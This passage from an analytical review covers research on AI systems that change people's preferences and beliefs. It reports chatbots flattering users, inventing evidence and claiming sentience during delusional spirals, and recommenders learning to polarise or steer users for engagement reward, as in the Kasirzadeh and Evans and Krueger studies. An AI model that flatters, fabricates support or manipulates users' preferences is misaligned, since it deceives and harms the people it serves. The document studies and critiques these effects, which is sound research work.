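Content is spread evenly around the circle, so every preference has the same amount of content near it. Sensitivity varies, with a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Under the paper's choice rule, a user at 80° who chooses from an even mix of all content gets an average value of 0.45 per choice, and a user at 270° gets 0.86. In training, the systems could use only six slates, each with a standard deviation of 60° around its centre. With a slate of that width centred on the user's own preference, the averages rise to 0.74 at 80° and 0.89 at 270°.

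The users start near 130°, much closer to the lower peak. Under random recommendations, they drift towards 80°. A reinforcement learning system with a long horizon pushes them the other way, and they cluster around 270°. A myopic system pushes them in the same direction, but much less strongly.

The table gives each system's total reward per user. The "Engagement" column measures the value of the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time. The next two columns measure the value of the same items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

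| System | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences on the random course | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner earned the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no net value by their initial preferences. A platform that tracked only engagement would see the improvement from 5.71 to 7.49 and miss this loss of value.

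### What the penalty buys

Carroll and colleagues treat the starting point and the random course as two "safe" paths. The penalty grows with the gap between the chosen items' value to the user now and the value they would have had on each safe path. With the weights they chose, a penalised system in effect maximises the sum in the last column.

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalised reinforcement learner got about 30% less than the unpenalised one, a drop that a company would notice. It also got less than the plain myopic system. However, its users stayed much closer to both safe paths. Its content suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Whether this respects users or merely resists change depends on why their preferences changed. The penalised myopic system improved on every measure, but Carroll and colleagues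 call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it pursues the penalised reward without looking ahead.

Adding up several baselines hedges against choosing the wrong one, and probably no objective removes the need to hedge. In later work on rewards that an AI system can influence, Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural objectives for such a system. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

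The results in the table also depend on the designer knowing how users change, which no platform does. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether a designer could learn this from logs. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them. The network received only slates and choices. It estimated the user's current preferences, the choice rule turned that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training corrected the network when the prediction was wrong. On the remaining histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true update rule.

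The designer still has to supply the choice rule, because choices alone reveal only the product of value and sensitivity. A user who values two items at 4 and 0 with a sensitivity of 1 behaves exactly like one who values them at 1 and 0 with a sensitivity of 4. The estimates were robust when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong, but got worse when it was further off.

A penalised system trained entirely against the learned model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with a true sum of 15.52 instead of 16.05. But the model overestimated the unpenalised system's score on the random course, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the systems correctly, which is enough to choose between two recommenders but not to certify that one is harmless. Half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content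 four times out of five, so the model was trained on plenty of behaviour close to the random course it had to predict. A real platform's logs might contain much less of that behaviour.

### If every preference earned the same

The incentive that Carroll and colleagues deliberately built into their setting comes from the gap between sensitivities of 1 and 4. If every preference had the same sensitivity and the content stayed evenly spread, 270° would have no advantage over any other point on the circle. Moving a user there from 130° would then reduce engagement with no later gain.

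Users' preferences would still shift, because users would still benefit from liking whatever fills their slate. The system would probably also keep two weaker incentives to shift them. With only six slates available, a user whose preference lies at the centre of one is easier to satisfy than a user whose preference falls between two. And when the system has to infer preferences from choices, moving users to a known preference may be easier than finding out what they currently prefer.

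The last of these incentives can be strong, as Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show with users who have no differences in predictability at all. Preferences and items are again directions, and the user rates each item by the cosine of the angle between them. If *p* is the user's preference and *q* the item, the next preference points in the direction of

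*p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*

where *p*·*q* is the rating and *η* sets how strongly users react. An item the user likes pulls them towards it, and an item they dislike pushes them away. The stronger the reaction, the larger the move.

Under this rule, each repeated showing of the same item divides the tangent of the angle between the user and the item by 1 + *η*. If *η* is 0.1 and a user starts 80° from an item, they initially rate it 0.17. After ten showings the angle is 65° and the rating is 0.42. After twenty, the angle is 40° and the rating is 0.76, and after thirty they are 18° and 0.95. Across 1,000 showings, the system loses about 13 of a possible 1,000 points. A user who started at 100° would move away from the item just as quickly and end up at the opposite point.

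So the system needs very little information about its users. Once it determines which side of the circle they are on, any item on that side will soon score close to the maximum. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics reward recommenders for changing people's preferences rather than learning much about them. If *η* is 0, this no longer holds. The same item earns 0.17 each time it is shown, or about 174 points in a thousand showings, and the system has to learn what the user likes.

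If the catalogue contains an item that matches a user exactly, the system can earn 1 every time by showing it, without changing the user's preferences. Steering is then unnecessary but only weakly discouraged, because a system that moved the same user by 80° would lose only those 13 points, a difference that a noisy learning process could easily miss.

When a catalogue has fewer items than users, the preferences of users near each item converge on it and lose their original variety. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse and distinguish it from polarisation, because it happens in many places at once and doesn't divide the population into two poles.

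### Keeping preferences where they were

Dean and Morgenstern then consider an alternative reward, the cosine of the angle between the user's present and initial preferences, which is highest when the preferences don't change. Always showing the closest available item fails because the user's preferences move to that item and stay there. The system does better by alternating at random between items on different sides of the initial preferences.

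Suppose one item lies 30° to the left of the user's preference and another 30° to the right, and the system is equally likely to show either. Each showing moves the user slightly to one side. On average, however, the part of the preference that points in the original direction grows by a factor of 1 + *η*cos²30°, or 1 + 0.75*η*, while any sideways deviation grows by only 1 + 0.25*η*, so the deviation shrinks after rescaling. With items at 60° on either side, the two factors are swapped and the user drifts away, so in this simple case the method needs content within 45° of the user's preference. The user also rates the 30° items at only about 0.87 indefinitely, whereas repeating one of them would have brought the rating close to 1.

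The guarantee also requires users to become less impressionable over time, because with a constant *η* their preferences never stop fluctuating. The system must also know users' initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings can in principle reveal these if the items shown are varied enough, but they leave developing an algorithm that handles noisy ratings to future work. Like any penalty based on the starting point, the reward also discourages changes that users might welcome.

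Users in these models never resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to prevent large changes in their innate preferences. A recommendation shown to these users therefore may not affect them.

### Three effects from psychology

Carroll and colleagues took their update rule from economic theory, and Dean and Morgenstern took theirs from models of polarisation. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that modellers should start from experiments on people. They criticise an early version of the preference-shift study for not discussing whether the theory of chosen preferences applies to recommenders. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers.) They also turn three well-known psychological effects into update rules. In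 the table, *π* is the user's preference, *v* the item, *b* a fixed personal baseline and *γ* the strength of the effect.

| Effect | Change in *π* at each step | Result of always recommending the top-rated item |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | *γ*(*v* − *π*) | Preferences settle on one item |
| Operant conditioning: people return to what surprised them pleasantly | *γ* × size of surprise × (*v* − *π*) if pleasant, or × (−*v* − *π*) if unpleasant | Liking grows, collapses and starts again elsewhere |
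| Hedonic adaptation: people return to their usual level | *γ*(*b* − *π*) | Preferences return to *b* |

Surprise is the arctangent of the difference between the present rating and a weighted average of past ratings, in which recent ones count for more. (The formula as printed subtracts in the wrong order, but the text makes the intended direction clear.)

The mere exposure rule is the same as plain averaging in the DeGroot model, with a recommender as the only source. Adding hedonic adaptation produces anchored averaging. If mere exposure has a strength of 0.1 and adaptation 0.01, the preferences of a user who keeps seeing one item settle ten elevenths of the way from their baseline to the item. Individual psychology may therefore also justify two rules from the study of group opinion, though that justification depends on the quality of the experiments.

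For mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues single out a study that showed people pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each further exposure to a shape raised its attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. As a rough conversion, these gains close about 7% and 1% of the gap for someone who starts at 4 and could reach at most 7. The paper's simulations use a strength of 0.1, which is therefore a little above the larger effect and ten times the smaller. Much of the older research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't read Japanese, so it is less useful for modelling news or video.

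In the experiments on hedonic adaptation, people rated how happy they were with something on a 100-point scale. Happiness with a sticker fell 4.5 points in three days. It fell 1.75 to 7.75 points for image search results viewed for six 10-second intervals, and about 12 points for paintings viewed for three 15-second intervals. For songs, it fell 15 points between the tenth second and the end of the first minute.

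These results pose problems for both rules. Repeated exposure made people like product shapes more and paintings less, so anyone modelling a recommender's effect on its users has to decide whether a recommended video is more like a product shape or a painting. The formula for hedonic adaptation also ignores what the system shows, so its users drift back to their baseline whether they have seen the same painting three times or never. The experiments, however, measured how people tire of a particular thing.

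Operant conditioning has the least direct support. Much of the research involves animals, and the closest parallel Curmei and colleagues found is a simulated shopping experiment in which many participants followed incentives such as price, shipping cost and delivery time. The experiment provides evidence about behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to preferences is an assumption.

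### How the best recommendation changes

Suppose a system is rewarded according to the user's ratings. Under mere exposure, it can repeatedly show the user an item until the user likes it. Ratings in this model depend on the lengths of the preference and item vectors as well as the angle between them, so once the user has settled on an item, the rating equals the square of that item's length. An item twice as long as another ends up with four times the rating, which gives the system an incentive to steer every user towards the longest item. If all items were equally long, they would all end up with the same rating and that incentive would vanish.

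Under operant conditioning, repeatedly showing users an item they like eventually turns them against it. In the simulations, a recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. At first this pleased the user, who moved towards the item and rated it higher still. But the user's expectations rose too, and once a rating fell slightly short of them, the preference moved back towards the opposite of the item. The recommender kept showing it, and the disappointments grew until the user liked almost nothing. Something else could surprise them only after their expectations had fallen. A system that planned ahead might do better by holding back its best content. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that they may point to a weakness in the formula.

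Under pure hedonic adaptation, nothing the system shows has a lasting effect on users' preferences. The system can only learn their baseline preferences and cater to them, so it cannot steer users.

When the effects act together, the outcome depends on their relative strength. With mere exposure and operant conditioning combined, users behaved much as they did under mere exposure alone, but halving the strength of mere exposure brought back the cycles. The main patterns also appeared when the recommender knew users' preferences exactly, so they come from the update rules, not from errors in estimating what users want. Curmei and colleagues did not test the rules against data from a working recommender and do not claim that the rules would fit such data.

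One simulation by Curmei and colleagues isolates what changing preferences add. If preferences are fixed, a recommender achieves the best possible trade-off between ratings and variety by using the logit rule, showing each item with a probability that grows exponentially with its predicted rating. They compared this with a "persistent" recommender, which shows only content in the direction the user has just been moving. With mere exposure at 0.1, the persistent recommender achieved both higher ratings and more varied consumption, because it kept users moving through the catalogue. A platform that judged its systems by engagement and diversity would therefore prefer the one designed to change people. With mere exposure at 0, the persistent recommender did worse than the logit one.

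## Users who reason by Bayes' rule and talk to a flattering chatbot

The users in the previous models change because of what they see or choose, whether or not it is true. A Bayesian user instead holds a belief about some fact and revises it only in response to evidence, using Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for doing this. If a chatbot can still lead such a user to a confident false belief, faulty reasoning is not needed to explain it.

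### Twelve reports in a row

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. They ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot reports a fact that supports the claim. The user expects such a report 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so the report multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds are now 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence. A second supporting report raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. After eleven in a row the user is 98.9% confident, and the twelfth raises the odds to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

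All of this depends on how the user thinks the chatbot chose its reports. If the user knew that it always finds or invents a supporting report, they would expect the same message whether or not the claim was true. The two probabilities would be equal, so after twelve messages the user would still think the claim 50% likely.

A reporter who never lies can exploit the same gap. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. The probability that the coin is biased towards heads is 0.89 if they decided beforehand which three flips to report. It is 0.06 if they report every head and nothing else, because the other seven flips must then have been tails.

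### A chatbot that agrees with whatever the user just said

Journalists and researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for long chatbot conversations that leave people confident in outlandish beliefs. Many blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy could have this effect on a user who makes no reasoning errors.

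Their simulated user is unsure about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at even odds. Vaccines are in fact safe. The user and the chatbot then talk for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
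3. With probability *π*, the chatbot flatters. It gives whichever report most raises the user's confidence in the opinion they just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule. A "naive" user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false claim. A naive user reaches that level once misleading reports outnumber correct ones by twelve. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of *π*. Catastrophic spirals were very rare without sycophancy and occurred in half of the conversations at *π* = 1. Even at *π* = 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

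A flattering chatbot also makes things up, which could mislead people by itself. As a comparison, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invents reports equally often but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every value of *π* above 0. The model is simple enough to calculate the rates directly from its rules:

| Share of replies that flatter or invent (*π*) | Flattering chatbot | Chatbot that invents at random |
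|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

Randomly invented reports mislead a naive user, who takes them for evidence, because a long run of them sometimes strongly favors one side by chance. Flattery adds a feedback loop, because a report that supports the user's last remark makes them more likely to repeat it, which brings another supporting report.

At *π* = 1 the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Under the model's rules, the first opinion the user expresses only makes that answer more likely, though Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to it. A user who starts by calling vaccines dangerous ends up convinced of it about 74% of the time. The others express the opposite view early on, and the chatbot validates that instead.

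Chandra and colleagues put *π* for current chatbots at roughly 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study of sycophancy in frontier models, but what the study measured only loosely matches *π*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The second figure seems closer to how often a chatbot will state a falsehood to please its user.

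### Truthful chatbots and wary users

To test whether it helps to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence, Chandra and colleagues simulated a "factual" flatterer, which can only choose between the two true pieces of evidence. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with *π*, and the increase was significant even at *π* = 0.1.

When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, this chatbot can support them if at least one of the two pieces points that way, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would support them 40% of the time. Since 64% is more than half, a user who already leans strongly towards the false claim tends to become surer of it. At *π* = 1, the model's rules give a spiral rate of about 15% for naive users, compared with 50% when the chatbot can make things up.

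Much of that protection comes from giving the chatbot only two pieces of evidence to choose from, a number Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. A chatbot that can search the web has far more. Even with ten pieces, at least one would support the false claim 99.4% of the time, so the ban on inventing evidence would hardly constrain the chatbot.

The other remedy is to warn the user. The "informed" user knows how the flattering chatbot works but not how often it flatters. They start by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, then estimate *π* and the truth about vaccines together. If the chatbot's evidence keeps matching whatever they just said, they infer a high *π* and discount what it tells them.

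The warning removes most of the effect. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the paper's chart for informed users only goes up to 1.5%, while the one for naive users goes up to 60%. A flattering chatbot that invents evidence still caused more spirals than an impartial one when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined once *π* reached 0.6, because users can easily detect such frequent flattery.

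With both remedies in place, the rate rose with *π* and was significantly above the impartial baseline when *π* was 0.2 or higher. The truthful flatterer was more dangerous to informed users than the one that can make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the truthful chatbot's flattery is harder to detect, and the figures are consistent with this. At *π* = 1, a chatbot that can make things up agrees with every remark, whereas a truthful one fails to support 36% of false opinions and 16% of true ones, so it looks more like an honest source.

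Even a user who fully understands the chatbot can be misled by unlucky evidence, and this ordinary risk makes up most of what remains after the warning. If a user starts at even odds, a conversation justifies odds of 99 to 1 for a claim only if it is at least 99 times as likely to occur when the claim is true as when it is false. So when the claim is false, at most one in 99 such users who understand their source will ever become that confident of it. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all values of *π*, so the rate can exceed the limit at some values only if it is below the limit at others.

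The paper's title mentions "ideal Bayesians", but the high rates are for the naive user, who calculates perfectly but makes a mistaken assumption about the chatbot. Without that assumption, the rate at *π* = 1 falls from 50% to below 1.5%.

Real people may benefit less from a warning. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. In studies the paper cites, some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

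### What the model leaves out

The simulation shows that even a rational user can spiral, but it doesn't estimate how many people do. Chandra and colleagues set its numbers arbitrarily, within a range they considered plausible, whereas other researchers have fitted a Bayesian simulated user to real persuasion dialogues. Chandra and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Small rates therefore matter, but multiplying this model's rates by the number of chatbot users would not give a valid estimate of how many people are affected.

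The results depend heavily on the even starting odds, and few people begin at 50% on whether they live in a false universe. If a naive user starts at 10% and the chatbot always flatters, inventing evidence where needed, the spiral rate is about 0.02%, lower than the 0.07% for an impartial chatbot. This is because the user mostly voices disbelief and the chatbot agrees. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing how the conditions compare, but this does not hold for a user who starts at 10%. To explain spirals into outlandish beliefs, the model would need users who raise an idea more often than they believe it, or a chatbot that treats a curious question as a stated opinion.

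The user also talks to no one else, reads nothing else and never leaves the conversation. Other sources would help, though perhaps less than expected. On average, three of every five honest reports point to the truth and two point away from it, a net gain of one report. A flattering chatbot that invents reports gives a convinced naive user one misleading report each time the user repeats the false claim. If the user trusted both sources equally, it would take more than five honest reports per flattering reply to correct their belief. Fewer would be enough early on, while the user still voices both opinions and the chatbot supports whichever one they voice.

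Later models add some of what is missing. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), genuine outside information can lead a user to give up a rigid false belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) places users in a social network and examines whether a few well-connected people who are aware of the problem can stop delusions from spreading.

The model also contains no steering. The chatbot receives no reward and chooses each reply without considering later ones. If a designer rewarded it for each reply that supports what the user has just said, a chatbot that can invent evidence would receive the same reward whatever the user believed, so it would have no incentive to change their mind. A truthful chatbot could find support 84% of the time for a user who is certain of the truth, but only 64% of the time for one who is certain of the falsehood. If it took future replies into account, it would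 therefore receive more reward by steering users towards the truth. An incentive to delude users would have to come from something else, such as deluded users talking for longer or giving higher ratings.

### Comparing the mechanism with real conversations

Batista and Griffiths tested the selection mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three had to be even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot instead gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. A chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses had about the same effect as the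 ordinary one.

This supports the idea that well-chosen true examples can keep people attached to a wrong guess, but the effect is far from a spiral. Confidence rose only slightly, the puzzle had no stakes, and most of the contrast arose because random sequences made people doubt their guesses.

The most detailed evidence on actual spirals comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered their logs through a survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every case is a spiral and there is no comparison group of heavy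 users who stayed well. The logs can show what happens during a spiral, but not how common spirals are or whether these chatbots flattered more than usual.

Moore and colleagues had a language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, which is consistent with a high *π*. But their definition of sycophancy is broader than the Bayesian model's and includes summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

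The chatbots also did more than select evidence on a question the user had raised. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. AI sentience came up in about half of the logs. A user who comes to believe that the chatbot is an awakened mind probably also changes how much they trust it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes people who trust a chatbot over outside sources or find mainstream knowledge irrelevant. The simulated naive user's trust never changes, because the update rule fixes it from the start.

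Real conversations are also usually shorter than the model's. With evidence of 3 to 2, a spiral takes at least twelve rounds, while the median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, or about seven exchanges. But real users carried their beliefs from one conversation to the next, and some had hundreds of conversations. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that emotional attachment may determine how much flattery a person hears, whereas the model fixes the number of rounds at 100.

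In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people recruited through the same channels to study who influences whom. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then predicted each label from the earlier ones. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. This supports the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

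The strongest influence, though, was the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. A delusional message from the user also had a powerful effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded within a turn or two, while the effect of the chatbot's own messages lasted longer. The simulated flatterer isn't influenced by its earlier messages. If its user voices a doubt, it supports the doubt, which gives the user a way out. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier messages may keep defending the delusion, so a real user could find it harder to recover than the simulated one does.

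Mehta and colleagues caution that their method shows patterns over time but cannot prove causes. A theory or story that runs through a long conversation could make successive chatbot messages similar even if none of them influenced the next. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment could test for causes, but it would have to induce delusions in participants, which the researchers rule out as unethical. They propose instead to train simulated users on real delusional conversations and use them in the tests that developers and researchers already run with simulated vulnerable users.

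## How the reward, the time horizon and the learning method produce steering

Unlike the flattering chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a system that learns from reward can earn more reward by changing people, even if nobody programmed it to. Whether it steers them depends on what earns the reward, how many future steps count towards it, and the training procedure, which can favour long-term plans that the designers meant to exclude.

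### Incentives a system has and incentives it can find

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Their example is a recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, it has an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. A myopic learning method can hide this incentive because it ignores how today's recommendation affects who visits tomorrow. Even if another method reveals the incentive, the system may not pursue it, because working out which articles make people leave may be too hard, or improving its predictions may earn more reward.

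A simulation in which no steering appears is therefore weak evidence by itself. Steering may not increase the reward, but the learning method may also have kept the system from acting on an incentive to steer, or the system may have had too little data to discover that incentive. In the last two cases, engineers who change only the training procedure may get a system that steers.

### Two tests without users

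Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learning method reveals such incentives. Neither environment contains users. In each, the system can do well in the intended way or by changing what it will face later.

In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error at the current step and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step, so it lowers the long-run error if that variance is above 0.25.

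The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the system plays against its own previous choice. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A system that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers gave future reward no weight, so the system should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

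Ordinary learning methods passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an automatic tuning method that trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the training settings. With large populations, systems trained this way often failed the tests, even though each copy still learned only from immediate reward. Failure was more common when the intervals were shorter.

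The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. A copy that keeps cooperating earns 0 at every step. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once, because it cooperated earlier, and then −0.5 at every step while it keeps defecting. It may get copied at the step where it earns 0.5, but it soon earns less than the cooperators and risks being overwritten. Selection therefore favours copies whose past choices left them in a good position, even though no copy plans ahead.

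Even without a population, a system that ignores future reward may not behave myopically. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. A system that usually repeats its last action mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore credits cooperating with a benefit that came from having cooperated the step before. The researchers had contrived the start by fixing the first state and adding one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these changes, the system always learned to defect.

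The researchers tried to fix this with "context swapping", which moves each copy to a different instance of the environment at every step, so that another copy collects the benefit of any investment. This brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly its normal level in both tests, except in small populations with very short intervals, where copies still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### Readers who warm to whatever they see

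The same paper applies population-based training to a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with more loyal types drawn more often. The recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The loyalty of that user's type then rises or falls, depending on how much the top article interests it. The type's interest in that type of article also always rises relative to its other interests.

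The last rule comes from research on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before. Krueger and colleagues write that greater perceived accuracy "presumably" means greater future interest. That step is doubtful, since a reader can find a familiar story more credible and still be tired of it.

In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience changed faster too, typically ending up as a single type of user after a few hundred steps. A more accurate recommender might change its users more for reasons unrelated to any hidden incentive, so the researchers also compared the two training methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy but smaller ones below it. The researchers take this to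 mean that only fairly accurate recommenders can detect the incentive.

The results also depended on the user types starting out about equally common and on loyalty changing faster than interests. In the main runs, the rates were 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests. The researchers suspect that rapidly changing interests alter the prediction task too abruptly for selection to exploit. Context swapping did not work here, and they consider it unsuited to this setting because the copies' audiences drift apart and need different recommendations.

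Since the users shift "by construction", the training method can only be responsible for the extra shift. If exposure did not change users' interests, there would be no drift for any method to speed up. The recommender could still gain by losing its less predictable readers, but that is not steering, because nobody's preferences change. If loyalty were also fixed, neither training method would change the audience.

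### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans study a recommender with a long horizon, so its learning method is meant to account for later clicks. They analyse its incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which squares represent the system's choices, circles represent the things those choices affect, diamonds represent rewards, and arrows show what influences what.

In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for interests that the system cannot observe, with an arrow from those interests to later clicks. It also needs an arrow from the system's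 recommendations to those interests, since what people read can change what interests them.

This means a recommendation can affect later reward by changing the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can change a user's interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. This definition does not depend on the learning method, so when tampering is learnable, the incentive is present in Krueger and colleagues' terms but not necessarily revealed. A system "exploits" tampering if its policy ever differs from the one it would have learned without its influence on the user's interests.

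Taken literally, the second definition is too easy to satisfy, because two training runs of the same system can differ by chance in some rarely visited situation. In practice, the paper relies on the overall pattern of recommendations, which is better evidence than a single difference.

A designer could remove the arrow from interests to the system's records by keeping no record of past clicks, but the system would then have nothing to learn from. Changing the reward is more promising. The system could model a user's preferences at the start and earn reward for the clicks this model predicts instead of for actual clicks. Showing a right-wing article to a left-wing user would then earn little reward now and no extra reward later. But the model would become outdated, so someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still see little of it. Carroll and colleagues' penalties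 on preference shifts, which also use fixed reference points, have a similar drawback.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

The simulation in the paper has five users, each defined by their chances of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles.

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
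| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In each episode, a Q-learning system makes 30 recommendations to one of these users, chosen at random, and has to infer from the clicks which user it is. Opposing articles polarise users by the same rule as in the two-round example with the moderate left user. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped click probabilities at 0.75 so that no user would end up clicking on everything.

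With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it identify their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users had by then become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training data, such as an "extremely left" user who clicks on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the others.

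The centrist serves as a control, because the update rule does not apply to centrists. The system did not try to polarise this user and mostly showed them centrist articles. The right-wing phase disappears when the user cannot be polarised, so the learning method alone does not produce it.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a crude policy by hand that recommends sources at random for ten steps, then keeps showing whichever has had the best click rate. It earned about as much reward as the trained system, which they find worrying because the system still settled on steering in repeated training runs. The result also suggests that a platform might give up very little by choosing the safer, handwritten policy.

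The crude policy also causes some polarisation, by accident. About three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. If each of these raises own-side clicking by 10%, the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 0.4 to about 0.55 before the policy settles on a source. Part of the policy's reward therefore comes from polarisation.

Commercial recommenders of this type mostly use deep Q-learning, which relies on a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simpler version of Q-learning because it provably converges on the highest-reward policy, whereas deep Q-learning might converge on a harmless policy even when steering would produce more reward. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that steering increased reward in this environment, but weaker evidence that a commercial system would learn to steer.

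### How strong the polarisation has to be

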